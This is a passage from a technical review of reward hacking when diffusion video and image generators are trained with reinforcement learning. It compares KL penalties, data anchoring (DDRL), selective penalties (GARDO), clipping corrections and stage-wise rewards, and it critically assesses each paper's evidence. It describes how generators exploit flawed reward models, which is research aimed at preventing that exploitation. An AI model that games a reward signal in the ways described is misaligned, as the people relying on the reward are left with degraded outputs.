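reverse KL = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / p₀(x))

forward KL = Σ p₀(x) · log(p₀(x) / p(x))

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's outputs, while the forward KL averages over the reference model's. The table compares the two KLs for two changes, each involving only two kinds of clip.

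| Change during training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equally common styles falls from 50% to 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Hacked clips rise from 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The forward KL penalises the loss of a style more heavily than the reverse KL does, but is more lenient towards the rise of a new kind of clip. On these numbers, the reverse KL seems to protect better against hacking. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also found that the reverse KL worked better for a language model trained on mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept the answers more varied than was useful.

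The two penalties also have different optima. With the reverse KL, each output's probability grows exponentially with its reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for the forward KL:

p(x) = β · p₀(x) / (λ − reward(x))

The constant λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 1% of the reference model's clips are hacked and score 0.2 more than the rest. The table gives the percentage of hacked clips at each optimum.

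| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 51.0 |
| 0.04 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99 | 95.1 |

The reverse KL allows far fewer hacked clips than the forward KL when the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, the forward KL preserves about 5% of normal clips, while the reverse KL preserves about one in five million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that no output's probability reaches zero at the reverse-KL optimum, but one in five million is of little practical use. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a KL penalty only opposes pressure towards the highest reward, so developers have to tune its strength carefully.

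### Is the penalty reliable on unfamiliar clips?

The formulas assume that p₀(x) is known exactly. In practice, the reverse penalty compares the reference and trained networks' predictions at every latent the trained network reaches. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison becomes unreliable when reinforcement learning leads to latents unlike those the reference network was trained on.

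In the second example above, suppose the reference network behaves as though 10% of its clips were hacked, when the true share is 0.1%. The reverse penalty for reaching 50% hacked clips then drops from 2.76 to 0.51. A forward penalty calculated from real clips doesn't use the reference network's estimate, so it stays at 0.69.

Ye and colleagues tested the usual KL penalty by training NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos2.5 using Flow-GRPO, with the penalty weight β set to 0.1. The KL divergence levelled off about halfway through training, but clips from later in training had unrealistic noise textures.

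The result shows that clips can be poor even when the divergence is stable, but it does not prove that the reference network's predictions caused the problem. The divergence can be stable but large, and a model can keep changing while staying equally far from the reference.

#### Anchoring training to a data set

Their alternative is DDRL, short for data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning. For each rollout, the developer also takes a clip from a data set, adds noise to it and trains the network to predict that noise. The two parts of the loss are

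loss = squared prediction error on the data − (advantage / β) · log probability of the rollout's step

The first part is the ordinary diffusion loss, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the data to the generator. It gives the network a reliable target no matter how strange its own clips become. It also removes the need to keep a reference model in memory during training.

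Ye and colleagues prove that a version of this objective has the same exponential optimum as the usual penalty, except that the data set replaces the reference model. However, the proof requires a transformation of the reward that they leave out of training, and they note that just swapping the reverse KL for the forward KL produces a different optimum. The support for DDRL is therefore mainly empirical.

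In the main evaluation, 15 people made about 9,600 comparisons without knowing which method produced each clip. The table shows DDRL's lead over each alternative in the runs that used VideoReward's average score as the reward. The lead is the percentage of comparisons DDRL won minus the percentage it lost.

| Generator and task | Original generator | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, from text | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
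| 2 billion parameters, from an image | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 14 billion parameters, from text | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, from an image | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

DDRL also led all 12 comparisons where the reward averaged five VBench measures. If each of the 24 comparisons had about 400 votes and half were ties, the standard error of a lead is about 3.5 points. The smallest leads are therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all 24. About half the voters had co-written the paper and may have recognised each method's typical faults.

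DanceGRPO often earned a higher reward than DDRL but produced clips that people liked less. On the smaller text-to-video generator, its reward was 0.715, compared with 0.604 for DDRL and 0.408 for the original model. Its visual and motion scores rose, but its text-alignment score fell from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL improved all three scores, and Flow-GRPO did the same on the larger generator.

The votes are less damaging to the other methods than Ye and colleagues suggest. In 12 of 16 cases, DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO came closer to DDRL than the original generator did, which indirectly suggests that they usually improved the clips too. These runs lasted only 128 rounds and used averaged weights. When the smaller generator trained for 256 rounds, people clearly preferred clips from the original generator to those from DanceGRPO and from Flow-GRPO with a β of either 0.001 or 0.01, so stopping early probably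 prevented much of the damage in the 128-round runs.

After 256 rounds, DDRL won 32% of comparisons with the original and lost 16%. All the percentages in this test are even numbers, which suggests 50 comparisons per method. If so, DDRL had 16 wins and 8 losses, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the other runs won at most 8% and lost at least 32%, so the evidence that they made the model worse is stronger than the evidence that the longer DDRL run improved it.

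The main video comparison also did not include a run that continued with the diffusion loss alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from further training on good videos. An image experiment by Ye and colleagues avoids part of this problem. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text correctly and anchored it to images from the original generator, so the anchor added no better examples. Text accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.823 with DDRL and to 0.845 with Flow-GRPO. But people preferred DDRL's images by 22.1 points, because Flow-GRPO tended to simplify the scene around a large, central caption.

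An anchor to data can still be too weak. The generator in the CoRe study lost most of its motion with a frozen reward, despite a similar anchor. Ye and colleagues do not report dynamic degree, and the five VBench measures they used as a reward do not include it, so their results do not show how well DDRL protects against still clips.

### Penalising only doubtful clips

A KL penalty also holds back useful changes. *GARDO* (2025) therefore applies a relatively strong penalty only to samples whose reward is highly uncertain. It estimates the uncertainty with several existing reward models but trains on the score of one. If a clip scores well on the training reward but the other models disagree, the high score may be an error.

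In the experiments, GRPO without a KL penalty reached a high reward but did poorly on aesthetic quality, human preference and diversity, which it had not trained on. With both GARDO's selective penalty and its updated reference model, the generator learned about as fast as with no penalty and hacked the reward less. GARDO also adjusts the advantages to favour diverse samples, which raised the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95 with GenEval as the reward.

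The selective penalty depends on the reward models making different mistakes. When Hong and colleagues tested models on deformed images, several did not reliably prefer the clean image. If all the models overrate outputs with the same fault, their scores agree, and the penalty does not apply where it is needed.

GARDO also updates the reference model during training, so that an outdated reference does not hold the generator back. This changes the optimum. Suppose a run reaches the reverse-KL optimum, makes the trained model its new reference and then trains to the optimum again. The result is

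p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(2 · reward(x)/β) / Z

which is the optimum for half the original β. In the example with 1% hacked clips and a β of 0.1, their share rises to 6.9% after the first stage, 35.5% after the second and 80.3% after the third. GARDO's selective penalty is meant to prevent this, but the protection again depends on the reward models disagreeing about the hacked clips. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model's weights as the reference for language models, which also lets the reference drift.

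### Correcting the limit on each update

GRPO's limit on the probability ratio works best if the ratios are centred on 1, but averaging over the numbers in a latent pushes them lower. Suppose an update shifts the mean of every number by a fifth of a standard deviation, in directions unrelated to the sampler's noise. The logarithm of the ratio for each number then averages −0.02, with a spread of 0.2. Averaging over a million numbers reduces the spread to 0.0002 but leaves the −0.02, so the ratio is about 0.98 for good and bad clips alike. If the sampler adds half as much noise at another step, the same absolute shift gives a ratio of about 0.92.

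When flow-matching generators are trained, the upper clipping limit restrains how much the probability of good videos can increase. This limit takes effect later than intended, by an amount that differs between steps, so training can reinforce a video too strongly if the reward model has overrated it. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the clipping.

With Flow-GRPO, a separate "gold" score, like the one Gao and colleagues tracked for language models, fell continuously as the training reward rose, and the images lost variety, detail and agreement with the prompt. With GRPO-Guard, the gold score stayed stable at a similar training reward. This is possible because very different sets of images can have the same average reward. GRPO-Guard does not remove the reward model's errors, so the result is better evidence that it delays hacking than that it reaches a safe optimum.

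### The starting model and the size of the group

Without prior supervised training, Wan-R1 learned almost nothing.

| Starting point | Exact match | Success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wan generator | 0.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |

Both rows show results after reinforcement learning. Before training on mazes, the original generator had a success rate of 6.9% and a precision of 6.6%, so reinforcement learning did not improve it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the generator producing too few correct paths for training to reward, but when hardly any clip follows the path, small differences in maze fidelity can also determine the advantages.

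This problem is smaller when the reward can distinguish between ordinary clips. Ye and colleagues applied DDRL directly to a pretrained Cosmos generator and reached VideoReward scores comparable to those from a run that began with 20,000 rounds of supervised training. But DDRL's diffusion loss already includes supervised training on good videos, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone would be enough.

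GRPO estimates the average reward more accurately with larger groups. The standard error of a group's mean reward is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the square root of the group size, so it is half a standard deviation for four clips and a quarter for 16. Zhu and colleagues found that VideoRLVR solved more mazes with larger groups, and that groups of four or fewer gave noisy advantages. They chose 16 because larger groups brought little further benefit, while generation time grew in proportion to group size.

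They measured maze success, not hacking. Larger groups might make some hacks easier to find. If 1% of clips are hacked, a group of four contains at least one about 4% of the time, and a group of 16 about 15% of the time. A single hacked clip that earns full reward also gets a larger advantage in the larger group (3.87 compared with 1.73), just as a single correct clip does.

### Which denoising steps to train

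Early denoising steps largely determine a clip's layout, while later ones refine its details. Zhu and colleagues therefore added noise and trained only in the first ten of the 20 steps used to generate each clip. On mazes, this cut the time per training step from 156 to 93.5 seconds, and the success rate was 72.2% instead of 72.3%, a difference of one maze in 1,000. Leaving out the later steps might also make it harder to exploit a reward through fine texture, but they did not test this. All steps share the same weights, so training can still change the later ones.

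Generating the training clips with fewer denoising steps also saves time. Liu and colleagues tested this with Wan-R1 and always used 50 steps for the final test.

| Steps during training | Exact match | Success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.7 | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 73.6 | 79.7 |

The paper describes the results with five steps as noticeably worse than with 50, but the two settings differ in exact match by only two mazes out of 72. Coarse training clips may be enough for a tracker that only has to locate a ball, though a reward for fine detail could need more steps.

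#### A different reward for each stage

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that reward hacking comes from repeating the final reward at every denoising step, as GRPO normally does, because that reward has little to do with what happens at some steps. Their method, Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO), divides denoising into three stages:

- While the image is mostly noise, the reward increases with the latent's distance from its starting noise.
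- Once a structure has formed, SGPO uses the preference reward and adds a bonus for larger changes between steps if they improve the match to the prompt.
- When the structure has settled, the reward penalises distance from the image that the original generator makes for the same prompt.

Repeating the final image's score at every denoising step is a doubtful explanation for hacking. Every step contributes to the final image, so rewarding each step with that image's score still increases the expected final reward on average. Repetition makes the updates noisier because it does not identify which step helped, but it does not change what training maximises. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO for generators similarly treats the shared reward as a credit-assignment problem, and describes methods that compare individual decisions by branching from the same partly denoised image. SGPO also changes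 the objective, and the pull towards the original images could limit hacking even if repetition did not cause it.

Yan and colleagues compared methods at the same level of reward by training Stable Diffusion v1.5 until its aesthetic score rose from 5.51 to about 6. A measure of diversity fell from 0.646 to 0.601 with DDPO, the method that Black and colleagues introduced, but was 0.653 when SGPO was added to DDPO. The ImageReward score, which neither run trained on, was 0.897 with DDPO and 0.998 with SGPO added. This is better evidence than a comparison after equal training time, although the aesthetic score was slightly lower with SGPO (5.97 compared with 6.00).

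Another experiment used PickScore as the reward and removed parts of the method. The Inception score measures the quality and variety of images.

| Version | Aesthetic score | Inception score | Hours to reach a PickScore of 22.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.310 | 21.91 | 10.41 |
| Same exploration bonus at every stage | 5.674 | 22.59 | 8.02 |
| Middle-stage reward only | 5.732 | 22.61 | 8.95 |
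| All three stages | 5.808 | 23.92 | 6.59 |

A fixed exploration bonus without separate stages produced almost three quarters of the aesthetic gain but only a third of the gain in Inception score. The stages seem to help mainly with variety and speed. All these experiments used images. Yan and colleagues report that even SGPO lost some quality late in training, which they attribute to inevitable over-optimisation of the reward.
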